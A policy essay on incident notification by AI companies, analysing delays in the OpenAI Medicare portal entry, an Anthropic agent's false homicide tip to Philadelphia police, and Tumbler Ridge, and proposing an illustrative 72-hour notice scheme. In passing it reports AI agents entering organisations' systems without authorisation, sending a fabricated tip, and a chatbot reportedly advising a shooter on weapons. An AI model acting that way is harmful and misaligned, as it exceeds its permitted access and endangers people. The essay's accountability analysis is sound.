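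The calculation leaves out that people stop reading a company's warnings if they keep turning out to be false, and that the owner may be able to settle the question in an hour by checking its own records.

The companies now accept most of this in principle. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had taken three days to notify the organisations its models entered in July. On 7 October, the day after Orr's testimony, it told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip, nine days after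 finding it.

### Acceptable reasons for delay

A police investigation is the most widely accepted reason to delay a notice. If a hacker has manipulated an AI agent, for example, a letter to the victim could alert the hacker too. But a company might cite an investigation even when the police don't object to the notice. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, deals with this by allowing the delay only if a law enforcement official states that notice would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. A written statement must specify how long the delay should last. An oral statement can delay notice for at most 30 days unless the official follows it up in writing.

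A notice may also endanger the person who receives it. Someone who asked a chatbot how to leave a violent partner could be at risk if the partner reads an email about the conversation. In such cases, the company should find a safer channel, perhaps a neutral message that asks the user to sign in. A short delay to arrange this is reasonable.

An unrepaired flaw justifies delaying only the public announcement. Delay is also reasonable while someone is actively trying to confirm who owns the system. Legal review and an unfinished internal investigation are not good reasons to wait, though companies will want to use them. Lawyers can check a five-line notice in a day, and the company can send a second message later if its investigation finds more.

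### Why deadlines don't speed up detection

The American state deadlines that Fischer and Presta summarise run from discovery, so they can only shorten the delay between discovery and notice. If Anthropic had followed a 72-hour rule after discovering the Philadelphia tip, the police would have heard 75 days after their website received it instead of 81. The rule would have made no difference to the three organisations that Claude models entered, because Anthropic notified them within about 72 hours of discovery anyway, and the months they waited came before Anthropic discovered the incidents.

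A notification deadline that starts when the incident happens would include the time before the company discovers it. But a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so it would be fined for incidents that no reasonable search could have found, or would treat the fines as an operating cost.

A better approach is to set a separate deadline for searching test records. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Suppose a rule had required the company to search the records of every test within 30 days and notify owners within three days of a finding. If the search had worked, Services Australia would have heard about its portal by 22 July, 50 days before the email arrived. That is nearly twice as many days as a 72-hour limit alone could have saved. However, the review that found the incident covered billions of runs, and a company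 that must search every month may look for fewer kinds of problems.

### Private conversations and bereaved families

A company discloses a user's data if it tells a town that a killer used its chatbot and that it banned her for how she used it. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, partly because they expect nobody else to read them. If companies published the conversations of anyone later accused of a crime, some users in distress would probably stop confiding in chatbots, including many who would never hurt anyone. The EU's privacy law doesn't protect users who have died, but their transcripts may also describe relatives or classmates who are still alive.

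Publication can also interfere with an inquiry. Witnesses who have read a transcript may struggle to separate what they remember from what they read, and jurors may see the worst lines before any lawyer explains them. This is a practical concern in California, where families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have filed dozens of claims against OpenAI.

These are good reasons not to publish a transcript, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that an account existed, the date the company banned it, and whether anyone told the police. OpenAI could have given the families those facts in February without revealing any of the conversations.

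After OpenAI refused to give the records to the province, families could still learn their reported contents from the press. On 24 September, three days after announcing the refusal, British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article about alleged exchanges in which the chatbot vividly described what a shotgun could do in a classroom (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a further account that quoted the chatbot, appeared on 3 November in The Tyee, a news site in the province. Later that month, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, according to Joveski (2026) in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*.

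A parent in the town could therefore have come across new and graphic details without warning at least three times in two months. OpenAI may have had sound legal reasons for refusing, but the families needed someone to tell them what might become public and ask how much of it they wanted to know.

Police liaison officers keep families informed after other violent deaths. An officer can visit in person, explain what the investigation allows, and arrange for the family to hear before a news story appears. The officer can also adjust how much to tell each relative, which a letter can't do. In the Philadelphia case, only the police could identify the victim's family. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that department officials met representatives of Anthropic after learning of the tip, so the department was well placed to explain it to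 the relatives if they wanted to know.

Families may distrust police who deliver the notice, particularly in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a misleading headline could suggest that officers had ignored a warning. Local and provincial governments also have their own interests, and British Columbia was preparing to sue OpenAI by July. The company should therefore write a statement of the facts, including the name of someone who will answer questions, for the officer to hand over unchanged. Once a family has hired a lawyer, the company should contact the family through the lawyer.

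### An illustrative scheme

This scheme is illustrative, not existing law. A developer must notify the owner of an affected system within 72 hours of discovering the incident, through a contact who confirms receipt, and send a report to a regulator at the same time. The developer then makes a public statement when the owner has repaired the system or 30 days after the notice, whichever comes first.

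Australia's plans are less specific. After the Medicare incident, a government review recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting with time limits and explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near-misses early. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and intends to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Such a duty would have required notifying the victim of the Medicare incident, but only because the victim was a government agency.

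The table applies the illustrative scheme to the portal, and takes 12 August as the date of discovery.

| Step | What happened | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers the entry | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| Somebody at Services Australia knows | 11 September | By 15 August |
| Central government knows | About 19 September | By 15 August, if the regulator passes on the report |
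| The public knows | 24 September | By 14 September |

Services Australia would have had at least 27 more days to close the hole. The requirement for a confirmed contact matters as much as the deadline, because 15 August was a Saturday and an email to the tip inbox could have sat there over the weekend. But the agency would still have learned of the entry 57 days after it happened, and OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 of those days.

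The public would have gained less. If notified on the latest permitted date, Australians would have waited 87 days from the entry instead of 97. In September, 13 days passed between the agency first seeing the email and the prime minister's announcement. At that pace, Australians would have heard around 28 August. A 30-day limit mostly helps when an owner is slow or prefers to keep quiet. If the system is still vulnerable when the limit expires, the statement should not name it.

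The scheme fits Tumbler Ridge badly. No agent had entered anything, so there was no owner to notify and nothing to repair. If the rule had instead required notice to the bereaved families through the police, the 72 hours would have ended on 15 February, since OpenAI was looking for a police contact on 12 February. That was five days before the Wall Street Journal's report, so the families could have heard the basic facts privately. But they would have heard them within five days of the killings and two days after the town's vigil, when a good liaison officer might well have advised waiting. The scheme would need to let the officer choose the day, provided that the family heard before the public did.

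The 30-day limit would have been useless, since the newspaper published long before it expired. OpenAI could also have disputed that the scheme applied, because nobody had established that the chatbot contributed to the shooting. A workable rule would have to cover suspected links, or companies would wait for a court to decide.

The scheme also would not have produced the warning that the province is suing over. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". When OpenAI's staff debated that call in June 2025, nobody had been hurt, so the 72 hours would not have started. Only a duty to warn would have applied, and that duty depends on predicting harm, which is difficult.

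The scheme also fails people affected through somebody else's system. If hiring software wrongly rejects 400 applicants, the employer, as the system's owner, would receive a prompt and accurate notice but might not tell any of the applicants. The rule would have to require the employer to pass the notice on, and the regulator's copy of the report would be the only way to check that the employer had done so.
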